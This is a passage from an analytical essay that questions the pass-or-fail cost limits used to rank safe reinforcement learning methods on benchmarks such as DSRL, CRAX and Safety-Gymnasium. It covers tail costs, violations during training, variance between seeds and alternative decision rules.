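The case for a cutoff therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that the limit means something outside the benchmark. Ray and colleagues left the choice of limit to the designer of each system and gave no reason for their own limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues describe the limit in CRAX as adjustable, so users can make a task harder or easier. Neither group derived its limit from an acceptable amount of harm.

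Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive limits for "soft" constraints such as wear or battery use. But where a unit of cost stands for a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person, they argue that no positive amount is acceptable. In their view, using a positive limit confuses the specification of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. The amount of violation that methods needed to learn ranged from well below 1 on the speed and circle tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks. A limit chosen to allow learning therefore depends on the task and the algorithm, and may have little to do with safety.

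*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a method that plans with a learned model of the environment and uses a threshold on predicted cost as an adjustable setting. With a very low threshold, the robot explored too little and learning stalled, but violations rose steeply when the threshold was higher.

A limit of zero avoids the choice. It also removes the problem with averages. Costs can't be negative, so if their average is zero, the probability of an episode containing anything unsafe is also zero.

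To test the effect of a positive limit, Wagner and colleagues trained four existing methods with limits of 0 and 15. They measured the share of episodes without any violation, and the "safe reward", which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. They concluded that on the easier tasks, the looser limit made the methods much less safe without substantially improving reward. Their results on Car Circle, where a car-like robot earns reward for circling quickly inside a boundary, are more mixed than that:

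| Method | Safe reward, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | Violation-free episodes, limit 0 | Violation-free episodes, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 6.8 | 81% | 44% |
| RCPO | 10 | 9.4 | 90% | 61% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 8.3 | 99% | 54% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 | 11 | 97% | 69% |

All four methods became less safe under the looser limit. The conclusion about reward fits the first two, but CPO and its variant C-TRPO earned far more reward. With a limit of zero, these two had mostly moved back and forth near the centre of the circle and earned little.

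A limit of zero is also impractical as a pass mark because almost nothing meets it. Wagner and colleagues compared 11 methods, including their own, on seven tasks. The only result with an average cost of 0.0 was CPO's, on a task where a hopping robot must keep to a speed limit. On the other six tasks, every method would have failed the safety-first rule, leaving no winner. On the task where a Point robot has to reach goals among many hazards, the lowest cost was 8.7.

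Lagrangian methods have a particular problem when the cost limit is zero. Their multiplier falls only when the cost is below the limit, and costs can't be negative, so the multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available. This suits a limit of zero, but SB-TRPO can't directly target a positive limit.

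Even Wagner and colleagues needed a cutoff to present their results. In their main table, a method can have the best safe reward only if at least 50% of its episodes had no violations. Researchers comparing today's methods need some way to rank those that don't meet a zero limit, though zero may well be the right goal for a robot that works near people.

### Limits that keep a comparison informative

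Other researchers vary the limit by task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) used a limit of 5 for three speed-limit tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They argue that a uniform limit is often uninformative, because a loose one makes easy tasks trivial and a tight one makes hard tasks impossible.

They checked this by repeating their experiments with a limit of 20 on every task. The table gives the results for PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs. The other three methods had to learn the constraint from preferences between pairs of episodes.

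| Task | Original limit | Return at original limit | Return at limit of 20 | Cost at limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | 20.8 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | 19.5 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | 19.7 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | 19.8 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | 18.5 |

Li and colleagues report that returns on Push and Button fell to near zero for all methods, making the methods impossible to tell apart. "Near zero" is a bit strong, since PPO-Lagrangian's return fell by 62% on Push and 71% on Button. On Push, three of the four methods did have similar returns, between 1.77 and 1.90, but the fourth had only 0.73. Their costs ranged from 14.4 to 28.2, so the safety-first rule would still have separated some of them.

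The evidence that a cost limit of 20 is too loose for the speed tasks is weaker. Returns rose by at most 7%, but PPO-Lagrangian's cost settled close to 20 on all three tasks, which suggests the limit was still binding.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that a tight limit can squeeze the differences in return on a hard task. That is a sensible reason for a benchmark designer to vary the limit, but it has nothing to do with how much harm is acceptable. Li and colleagues charge 1 for each collision in the navigation tasks, so the robot may have twice as many on Button as on Goal because Button is harder. (Limits that differ between papers also make their results hard to compare.)

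People accept more risk when a task is difficult and valuable, as they do with surgery. This could be an objection to the cutoff, but it relies on accepting more harm in return for a greater benefit, which the third premise rules out. The benefit would also have to be real, and a simulated robot that presses buttons doesn't provide one.

### Limits set by engineers and regulators

Engineers often get their limits from things that don't depend on the methods being compared, such as a device's memory or a battery's capacity. Exceeding these limits also has obvious consequences, since a program that needs too much memory won't run.

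Many engineering limits apply at every moment rather than to a total. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles to walk within limits on its speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of its feet on the ground. Exceeding a limit is a sign that the gait is getting worse at that moment. Staying under a limit on one step doesn't make it acceptable to exceed it on the next, so they argue that a cumulative budget describes such limits poorly.

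A road speed limit works similarly, since a driver can't make up for speeding by driving slowly later. It is also partly arbitrary, because danger doesn't jump at exactly 50 kilometres per hour, and the authority that chose the number had to balance safety against travel time. This gives some support to a benchmark limit, since it shows that a cutoff can be useful without marking a natural threshold. Drivers know the speed limit in advance, it applies to everyone, and a public body answers for it. A benchmark can copy the first two features by announcing its limit early and applying it to every method, but the third requires that someone responsible for a real system has set the number.

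### When the rule is the right one

The rule is reasonable for a delivery company with a fixed monthly fuel allowance. Suppose that unused fuel has no value at the end of the month, and that the vans stop if the allowance runs out. The company sets the allowance before it compares routing methods, and trains every method to meet it. Average fuel per trip is the right measure because multiplying it by the number of trips gives the total. Among the methods that stay within the allowance, the company should choose the one that delivers the most.

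If unused fuel could be sold, using less than the limit would matter, and return alone would no longer be the right tie-break. If the company could buy extra fuel at a high price, a penalty on the excess would describe its situation better than a cutoff. Ramirez and colleagues likewise limit their case to non-negotiable requirements and say that penalties or multi-objective methods may suit soft preferences better.

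The navigation tasks in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks meet fewer of these conditions. Their limit on unsafe events is fixed and available during training, but events below the limit are still unsafe. The rule would suit a real robot of this kind if the people responsible for it had decided how many unsafe events they could accept and saw no benefit in having fewer.

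## Differences the pass mark hides

A pass mark reduces a method's cost to pass or fail. Most benchmark tables still print the cost, so readers can recover some of the lost detail. Other differences disappear before the pass mark is applied, when researchers average over episodes or cost limits, or measure only the finished policy.

### Near misses and gross violations

In the main results table of DSRL, the offline benchmark, Liu and colleagues mark only BC-Safe as safe on average across 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and print the other six methods in grey. The grey methods include CDT, which imitates recorded behaviour that matches a desired return and cost, and CPQ, which estimates the value of each action and penalises unsafe ones. The last two columns below come from going through the 15 tasks one by one.

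| Method | Average return | Average cost (limit = 1) | Tasks within the limit | Average excess on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.27 | 0.60 | 13 of 15 | 9% |
| CDT | 0.48 | 1.01 | 6 of 15 | 41% |
| CPQ | 0.36 | 3.15 | 5 of 15 | 341% |

CDT exceeded the limit by 1% on average and CPQ by 215%, but both are marked grey. BC-Safe ranks first because no other method passes, although its return is 0.21 below CDT's. CDT's costs on the 15 tasks add up to 15.21 times the limit, so lowering its cost on any one task by 0.22 times the limit would have brought its average below the limit and moved it ahead of BC-Safe.

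CDT's near miss is partly due to averaging over tasks, though. It exceeded the limit on nine of the 15 tasks, by 12% to 68%, but very low costs on others, such as 0.01 on a speed-limit task, brought its average down. Counting passed tasks doesn't separate CDT from CPQ much either, because CDT passed six and CPQ five. They differ more in how far they exceeded the limit. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit on one button-pressing task, while CDT's highest cost on any task was 1.7 times the limit.

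### Slack among the methods that pass

On PointGoal1, the easier Goal task for the Point robot, BCQ-Lag had a return of 0.71 and a cost of 0.98, while CPQ had a return of 0.57 and a cost of 0.35. Both count as safe, so BCQ-Lag ranks higher because of its return. But CPQ's cost could almost triple before it exceeded the limit, whereas BCQ-Lag's could rise by only 2%. Someone who expected the real environment to be a little harsher than the simulator might reasonably prefer CPQ.

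Staying far below the cost limit isn't always an achievement. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues also tested SACLag, a Lagrangian method that reuses old experience. Under a limit of 25, it ended with a cost of 5.4 on the Goal task and 0.4 on a speed-limit task for a four-legged robot. PPOLag used most of the allowed cost on both tasks and earned more return. SACLag was the safer method if cost below the limit is still harmful, but otherwise its lower cost had no benefit. Readers can't apply either view if both methods are just labeled "safe".

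Sometimes a method's main advantage is how far its cost falls below the limit. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, tested several versions of a new offline method on six DSRL tasks and concluded that it consistently outperformed existing methods. One version, FAWAC-P, had an average return of 0.59 at a cost of 0.17, while CDT had a return of 0.69 at a cost of 0.93. Both pass, so the safety-first rule would rank CDT first on these averages. Compared with CDT, FAWAC-P gave up 0.10 of return to remove about four fifths of the cost. That is a good argument for FAWAC-P, but the rule gives no credit for the lower cost.

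### What splitting a scale loses

Statisticians call the practice of turning a continuous measure into two groups dichotomisation, and they have long warned against it. Jacob Cohen worked out its price in a 1983 article, "The Cost of Dichotomization". The basic calculation is short. Suppose that a measure $X$ follows a normal distribution, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $S$ be $+1$ above the median and $-1$ below it. The correlation between the measure and its label is

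$$\mathbb{E}[XS]=\mathbb{E}|X|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80 .$$

If another variable is linearly related to $X$, its correlation with $S$ will be only 0.80 times its correlation with $X$. The share of variance explained falls to $2/\pi$, or 64%, of what it was. A researcher testing whether a design feature lowers a method's cost would therefore need roughly 57% more results to detect a small effect from the labels than from the costs. An off-centre split loses more information, and if only 10% of results fall on one side, the label keeps 34% of the explained variance.

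These percentages don't carry over directly to benchmarks, where costs are far from normally distributed and many bunch up at the limit. The bunching probably makes the labels even less informative, since tiny differences then determine which methods pass.

Patrick Royston, Douglas Altman and Willi Sauerbrei made a similar case to medical researchers in 2006, in an article whose title calls dichotomising predictors in regression "a bad idea". They object to splitting a measure in two before analysing it, which still leaves room for a yes-or-no decision at the end. A company that has to approve or reject a robot needs a cutoff, but it can keep the measured cost until it decides, and so can a benchmark.

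### Bad episodes behind a good average

The cost in a benchmark table is itself an average, and it can conceal a few very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad those episodes get. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, sorted the costs from the lowest, $C_{(1)}$, to the highest, $C_{(100)}$, and averaged the ten highest:

$$\text{tail cost}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)} .$$

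A policy passes their test if its tail cost is at most 25, the number that usually limits the average.

Their first experiment covered five standard algorithms: CPO, FOCOPS, and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC. They used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the Point robot has to reach goals or press buttons, with one to four training runs for each of nine combinations of algorithm and task. None of the nine passed. The tail costs ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Only PointGoal1 had results for all five algorithms:

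| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

The safety-first rule would rank CPO first here because it is the only algorithm whose average cost is within the limit. But CPO earned about a ninth of the return of the best three, and its worst episodes were worse than theirs. A safety ranking based mainly on rare, severe accidents would put CPO fourth of the five.

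CPO's result is the only one in this experiment that fits the paper's title, since the other eight combinations were unsafe on average too. A second experiment, on four navigation tasks, added two more cases, both on a task where the Point robot pushes a block. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had an average cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. The tail cost can't exceed ten times the average, because the ten worst episodes can't cost more than all the episodes combined. OQ-SAC's result is at that limit, allowing for rounding, so nearly all of its cost came from a tenth of its episodes.

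The three navigation results that met the limit on average all failed it in the tail. This is strong evidence that a low average can hide severe episodes. It is weaker evidence about the methods that usually top a ranking, because none of these three policies did its task well, with returns of 2.9, −0.1 and 0.0.

Short training may be part of the reason, since Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps, compared with 500 million in CRAX. On the PointGoal task in *CSPO*, CPO had a return of 22.6 and a cost of 26.9, and PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 21.8 and a cost of 22.0. The tail cost of policies like these, which do the task well and end near the cost limit, would be more informative.

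The test is also very hard for any method that aims at the limit. The tail cost is higher than the average unless every episode has the same cost, so a Lagrangian method that settles at an average of exactly 25 will fail if its episode costs vary at all. The size of the tail cost matters more than the fact that it exceeds 25.

#### When the tail could be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail down on the navigation tasks, using four kinds of constraint:

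- switching from maximising return to reducing violations in states that the method predicts to be unsafe;
- telling the policy how much of its safety budget remains, and penalising it once the budget runs out;
- updating the Lagrange multiplier from the worst recent episodes instead of from the average;
- predicting the whole range of future costs for each action, and penalising the worst part of that range.

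The records cover 38 runs, each with a different configuration and a single seed. As the penalty on cost increased, return fell towards zero, but the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On the button-pressing task, the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420.

On three of the four tasks with speed limits, by contrast, OQ-SAC kept its tail cost within 25 for every seed. On the fourth, where a two-legged robot walks, it did so for four of five seeds, and the fifth had a tail cost of 28.3. Counting the Lagrangian methods too, eight results on these tasks had an average cost within the cost limit. All eight also had a tail cost within that limit when averaged over seeds, though three of them exceeded it for at least one seed.

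OQ-SAC combines exploration that favours promising actions with a penalty on the worst predicted costs. Tetteh and Fleming removed each part in turn on two tasks, and the method still passed for every seed. Training for a stricter limit also worked in some cases. On HalfCheetah, a running task, SAC-Lagrangian had a tail cost of 597 when trained for a limit of 25. When trained for a limit of 10, with one seed, it passed the tail test with a return of 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC.

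Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In every HalfCheetah episode they examined, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit and earned high returns. On the button-pressing task, it did both in only 7% of episodes. This explanation is plausible, but every success was on a speed-limit task and every failure on a navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

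They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using one seed. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27, while its tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. The policy trained with two hazards was an exception: it learned almost nothing, and its tail cost was 116 even though 94 of its 100 episodes were within the limit. Four of the ten worst episodes therefore cost at most 25, so the other six must have averaged more than 170. A benchmark that reported the share of safe episodes, which sounds like a stricter measure than the average, would have made this policy look very good.

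### Harm during training

Wins in CRAX also ignore violations during training, which would matter to anyone who planned to train a real robot the same way. Tomilin and colleagues measure these separately, with what they call cumulative violation. If $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's cost after $t$ training steps and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt .$$

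Cumulative violation is the average excess over the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. Suppose a method's cost is 75 for the first half of training and 20 for the second half, under a limit of 25. The excess is 50 in the first half and counts as zero in the second, even though the cost is then below the limit, so it averages 25. Dividing by the limit gives a cumulative violation of 1.

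Tomilin and colleagues calculated this for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS at the easiest level. On the humanoid speed-limit task, all four ended within the limit, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training. FOCOPS may have stayed within the limit largely because it barely learned the task, since a humanoid that hardly runs is unlikely to go too fast.

PPOPID and PPOLag usually end up close together, but PPOPID had lower cumulative violation on every task where either of them exceeded the limit. P3O had the most wins in CRAX, eight across all levels, but it also had the highest cumulative violation of the four methods on every task except Circle and two tasks where none of them ever exceeded the limit. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, which may be partly due to allowing more violations early on.

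Other researchers have proposed measures of how often violations happen, how large they are and how long they last. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the violation rate, the average size of the violations and the average cost over training. The rate and the size can improve by very different amounts. On a task where a car-like robot pushes a block, replacing a PID controller with the paper's own controller cut one algorithm's violation rate only from 52% to 47%, but cut the average size of its violations from 7.3 to 2.9.

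The same paper gives violation rates for finished policies on a swimming task. TRPO with a PID controller had an average cost of 21.3 and a violation rate of 38%, while PPO with a PID controller had an average cost of 22.4 and a violation rate of 28%. Both averages are below the usual limit of 25, but the TRPO method broke the limit more often despite its lower average.

*CSPO* measures the share of training epochs in which the average cost is over the limit, how many epochs a method takes to get back within the limit, and how much return it keeps while recovering. The first measure is another pass mark, applied once per epoch. It leaves out the first 30% of training, when a method may still be learning what is unsafe, so it measures stability better than total harm.

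Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two episodes with similar total costs. The longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is eight in one and three in the other. Their measure divides the longest run in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch of episodes, and averages these values over each third of training. They argue that one long violation does more harm than a few brief ones. This is convincing for a robot that lingers somewhere dangerous, but less so for collisions, where each new contact may injure another person.

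### Averages over several cost limits

DSRL tests each method under three cost limits, because a single limit doesn't show how well a method adapts. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for the driving tasks and those in the third simulator, Bullet-Safety-Gym. For each limit, Liu and colleagues divide the method's cost by the limit, then apply the pass mark of 1 to the average of the three ratios.

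Consider a policy whose cost is 15 whatever the limit. Under limits of 10, 20 and 40, its ratios are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. They average 0.875, so the policy passes, although it exceeds the strictest limit by half. In general, a policy with a constant cost $C$ passes if

$$\frac{C}{3}\Big(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{40}\Big)<1,$$

which means any cost below about 17.1. For limits of 20, 40 and 80, the cutoff is about 34.3.

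A method that adjusts to each limit will have different costs under different limits, but Koirala and colleagues appear to have trained FAWAC with a single internal threshold for all three. If so, each policy has the same cost under every limit, and we can calculate that cost from the published average. On a task where a ball circles inside a boundary, FAWAC-P's normalized cost was 0.78, which corresponds to an actual cost of about 13.4. That meets the limits of 20 and 40 but exceeds the limit of 10, and the method still counts as safe.

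The averaging can also work against a method. Ratios of 2.2, 0.5 and 0.5 average 1.07, so a method that comfortably met two of the three limits would fail. Liu and colleagues tested three limits, which is more than most benchmarks do, but published one number instead of three. Separate columns would have shown which limits each method met.

### Whether printing the costs is enough

Defenders of the rule can reply that papers usually print the costs alongside the label. This is a good answer for near misses and slack. The DSRL averages show that CDT had a cost of 1.01 and CPQ had 3.15, and that BC-Safe was comfortably below the limit.

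The reply doesn't work for the other losses. Readers can't tell from an average cost of 19 that the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. They also can't tell from a final cost what happened during training, or from an average over three limits which of them a method broke. Researchers have to report these details separately or release the cost of every episode.

Even when the table includes costs, people may base their conclusions on the labels. There doesn't seem to be a systematic study of this, but a few examples are suggestive. *CSPO* describes its method as "outperforming all baselines" on the navigation tasks. On the task where a car-like robot has to reach goals, the method's return was 27.1 at a cost of 24.0, while PPO-Lagrangian had 27.7 at 26.8 and IPO had 27.4 at 27.1. The claim is correct only if methods above the cost limit are excluded. A reader can check this in the table,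 but a reader who remembers only the claim will think the new method earned the highest return.

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines in CRAX, which matches the two methods' win counts. The summary table that lists those wins also shows that P3O was safe on 71% of the tasks and PPOLag on 96%.

Later papers can also change a label by averaging over different tasks. In DSRL's full results, CDT has an average cost of 1.04 over the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, so it is unsafe. Koirala and colleagues reprinted its costs for six of the eight, leaving out the two with a four-legged robot, on one of which CDT's cost was 1.78. The average over the remaining six is 0.93, so CDT becomes safe even though its measured costs are the same. DSRL published only one cost per task, averaged over the three limits, so Koirala and colleagues could reprint only that. A reader of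 either paper would have to run CDT again to find out how it did under the strictest limit.

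## Chance results near the cutoff

Every cost in a benchmark table is an estimate that would change slightly with new seeds. The change rarely affects whether a method counts as safe if its cost is far from the limit. But Lagrangian methods and several others are designed to end at the limit, where a small change can determine which method ranks first.

### The probability of passing

Some of the uncertainty comes from testing each policy on a finite number of episodes, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation. The rest comes from differences between seeds. Longer tests reduce only the first kind. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates each method on 10,000 episodes, but those episodes come from ten training runs, so the sample size for differences between runs is still ten.

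Write $\mu$ for a method's true mean cost, averaged over all the seeds that researchers could have used. Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of cost from seed to seed, and $n$ for the number of seeds. The measured mean then varies around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the standard error. If it follows a normal distribution, the probability that it falls below the limit $d$ is

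$$P(\text{pass})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

If the true mean is exactly at the limit, the formula gives $\Phi(0)$, or one half. More seeds don't change this, because there is no difference between the mean and the limit to detect. A Lagrangian method that works perfectly under a binding limit has its true mean at the limit, so it is equally likely to pass or fail. If five such methods compete, the chance that they all get the same verdict is 1 in 16. Otherwise, the rule ranks some of them above others that are equally safe.

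Running more seeds makes a method whose true mean is below the limit more likely to pass, but the improvement is slow. To pass 95% of the time, its true mean has to be 1.645 standard errors below the limit, and halving that distance takes four times as many seeds.

### PointButton1 and PointGoal1

Spoor and colleagues trained three versions of PPO-Lagrangian with ten seeds on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One version kept the multiplier fixed at a value chosen for each limit, one used the ordinary update rule, and one used a PID controller. The table covers two of the tasks at a limit of 25. The last two columns are calculated from the published standard deviations.

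| Task | Multiplier | Return | Cost (standard deviation) | Standard error | 95% interval for true mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | Fixed | 3.79 | 14.11 (4.93) | 1.56 | 10.6 to 17.6 |
| PointButton1 | Ordinary update | 5.59 | 26.73 (2.30) | 0.73 | 25.1 to 28.4 |
| PointButton1 | PID | 5.41 | 24.85 (8.39) | 2.65 | 18.8 to 30.9 |
| PointGoal1 | Fixed | 23.80 | 25.48 (1.82) | 0.58 | 24.2 to 26.8 |
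| PointGoal1 | Ordinary update | 22.83 | 25.52 (0.56) | 0.18 | 25.1 to 25.9 |
| PointGoal1 | PID | 24.73 | 30.84 (1.98) | 0.63 | 29.4 to 32.3 |

On PointButton1, the PID version ranks first because it has the higher return of the two versions that passed. But its cost is only 0.15 below the limit of 25, with a standard error of 2.65, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the true mean is above or below the limit. If the true mean were 27, the PID version would still pass 23% of the time, and if it were 23, it would fail equally often.

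With this spread and ten seeds, the PID version's true mean would have to be about 20.6 for it to pass 95% of the time. If its true mean were 24.85, it would need about 8,500 seeds to pass as often. If the PID version had failed, the fixed multiplier would have won with a return 30% lower.

On PointGoal1, all three versions failed, and Spoor and colleagues report no best method. The fixed multiplier and the ordinary update had almost the same cost, 25.48 and 25.52, but the fixed multiplier's true mean could easily be below the cutoff of 25. The ordinary update varied so little between seeds that its true mean is very probably above 25, though only by about 2%, which is trivial in practice.

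These two tasks aren't unusual. Across the eight tasks at a limit of 25, the same calculation gives 24 intervals, and 13 of them include 25. Seven of the eight tasks have a winner, and on five of those the winner's interval includes 25.

The normal approximation is rough when a few seeds have very high costs. On HalfCheetah, the PID version had a mean cost of 16.76 and a standard deviation of 28.28. Since costs can't be negative, the distribution must be lopsided.

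Suppose that 95% of a method's training runs end with a cost of 10 and the other 5% with a cost of 400. The true mean is 29.5, which is over the limit. But 60% of the time, a test with ten seeds will include no bad runs. The method will then pass with a measured cost of 10 and no spread, and readers will be unable to tell from the table that some runs end at 400.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

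Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly uncertainty in CRAX results shrinks as seeds are added. They trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks and calculated 95% intervals for the final reward and cost. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. More seeds narrowed it only a little further, so they used ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the interval extended about 5% of the mean on either side on the Goal and Circle tasks and about 30% on three harder ones.

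These percentages average over reward and cost, so they don't give the uncertainty of any particular cost. For scale, 5% of 25 is 1.25, and FOCOPS failed the easiest Goal task by 0.1. Tomilin and colleagues chart intervals for the easiest level, but their full results table lists only means, so readers can't tell from it how certain each pass or fail is.

A narrow interval can also occur by chance. On two tasks, Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. The narrow interval would have given a researcher who stopped at three seeds no reason to run more.

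Another CRAX experiment gives a rough idea of how often verdicts change. To test the methods' settings, Tomilin and colleagues also ran the standard settings on three tasks with three seeds. For PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS, at least five of the 12 verdicts differ from those in the main results, which used ten seeds. On Point Push, all four methods failed by 0.2 to 0.4 with three seeds, but three of them passed with ten, and FOCOPS won the task. All five changes were from failing to passing, so chance may not explain everything, and the two experiments may have measured cost differently.

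### Who should bear the doubt

Testing laboratories have the same problem whenever they certify that a product meets a specification. JCGM (2012), a guide from an international committee on measurement, uses the formula above in reverse, starting from the measured value to find the probability that the true value meets the limit. If little else is known about the PID version on PointButton1, that probability is 52%.

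The guide also defines consumer's risk as the risk of accepting something that doesn't conform, and producer's risk as the risk of rejecting something that does. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for accredited laboratories, says that a pass-or-fail rule that reduces consumer's risk always increases producer's risk. When the measured value is compared directly with the limit, as in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks, each risk can be as high as 50% near the limit.

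#### A confidence bound on cost

A benchmark could protect the consumer by requiring the upper end of a confidence interval to meet the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use this rule for language models that should be helpful without being harmful. After training a model, they score its responses to reserved prompts for harmfulness and calculate

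$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the mean of the $m$ scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that $s$ is also an estimate. The procedure returns the model only if $U$ meets the limit, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

Chittepu and colleagues prove that if the mean score is normally distributed, the procedure returns an unsafe model with probability at most $\delta$. In their 30 trials with $\delta$ set to 10%, it returned no unsafe models. This is consistent with the guarantee, but every candidate model passed the test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe one.

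The bound is much looser in a benchmark that compares training methods, because the sample consists of seeds. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues reserved 4,000 samples for the safety test. With ten seeds and the same standard deviation, the bound would be more than 20 times as far above the mean.

On PointButton1, the 95% bound for the PID version is $24.85+1.833\times 2.65$, or about 29.7, which is above the limit of 25, so this version would fail. Applying the bound to all eight of Spoor and colleagues' tasks at the same limit would cut the two adaptive versions' combined passes from nine to three. The fixed multiplier would keep all six of its passes, because its costs on those tasks were far below the limit. It wins no tasks under the ordinary rule but would win five under the bound, with returns 2% to 30% lower than the original winners' returns.

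A confidence bound therefore hurts methods that use their whole safety budget, methods whose results vary a lot between seeds, and researchers who can't afford many runs.

#### A tolerance band

A tolerance band instead protects the producer by allowing small violations. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (2025) describes this approach in simulation studies, where the decision-maker sets the width of the band in advance. With a band of 1, any cost up to 26 would pass, and PointGoal1 would have a winner, the fixed multiplier.

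The band should be the same width for every method. ILAC lists a rule that rejects a result only if it exceeds the limit by more than its own measurement uncertainty, usually about two standard errors. On a hopping-robot task, the PID version had a cost of 26.56 with a standard error of about 5, so it would pass. The ordinary update on PointGoal1, at 25.52, would fail because its results were more consistent. This rule would reward erratic methods and discourage researchers from running more seeds.

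A fixed band avoids that, but it only moves the sharp cutoff from 25 to 26. Researchers who know about the band can also train for 26, which puts methods that gave up return to stay below 25 at a disadvantage.

#### An "undecided" class

ILAC also describes a rule with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional verdicts cover results too close to the limit for a clear pass or fail. A benchmark could merge them into one "undecided" class for any method whose interval includes the limit. Spoor and colleagues' 24 results would then be eight passes, three failures and 13 undecided.

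This remedy reflects the evidence most accurately, but it leaves most of the comparison unresolved. A Lagrangian method that settles exactly at the limit would usually stay undecided no matter how many seeds researchers ran. An unsafe method could also avoid a clear failure if researchers ran only two or three seeds, so the benchmark would have to fix the number of seeds or cap the standard error. ILAC gives examples of regulators who cap test uncertainty in this way.

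#### A stricter training limit

Researchers can reduce the risk of failing by chance without changing the benchmark if they train for a lower limit than the one used in the test. Spoor and colleagues raise this possibility because a method that passes on average can still fail on individual runs. Chittepu and colleagues similarly train against a deliberately pessimistic constraint to make the model more likely to pass the final test.

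Spoor and colleagues also trained each version for a limit of 10, which shows how much a large margin reduces return. On PointButton1, the PID version's cost fell to 15.56, which clearly passes at 25, but its return fell by 29%. On PointGoal1, the ordinary update's return fell by 71%, and the PID version's cost was still above 25.

A smaller margin would presumably sacrifice less reward, but researchers have to choose it before they know how much the results will vary. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOLag lost much more reward when they tightened the limit from 25 to 15 than it gained when they loosened it to 35. Leaving a margin therefore sacrifices a lot of reward for methods with erratic results, which need a wide margin, and on tasks where reward falls steeply as the limit tightens. It doesn't help methods such as PPOCost, which don't use the limit in training.

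### Ranks reported as tiers

The remedies so far change how a benchmark decides who passes, but a benchmark could also report how uncertain its final ranking is. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does this for language model leaderboards. The top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the winner's ability because the highest of many noisy scores is probably a lucky one, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

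Xu and colleagues draw random samples of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models on each sample and record how often each model takes each place. This gives every model a range of plausible ranks, and models whose ranges share at least one rank form a tier. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 percentage points of that score, and put 13 models in the top tier. The top tier had more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined.

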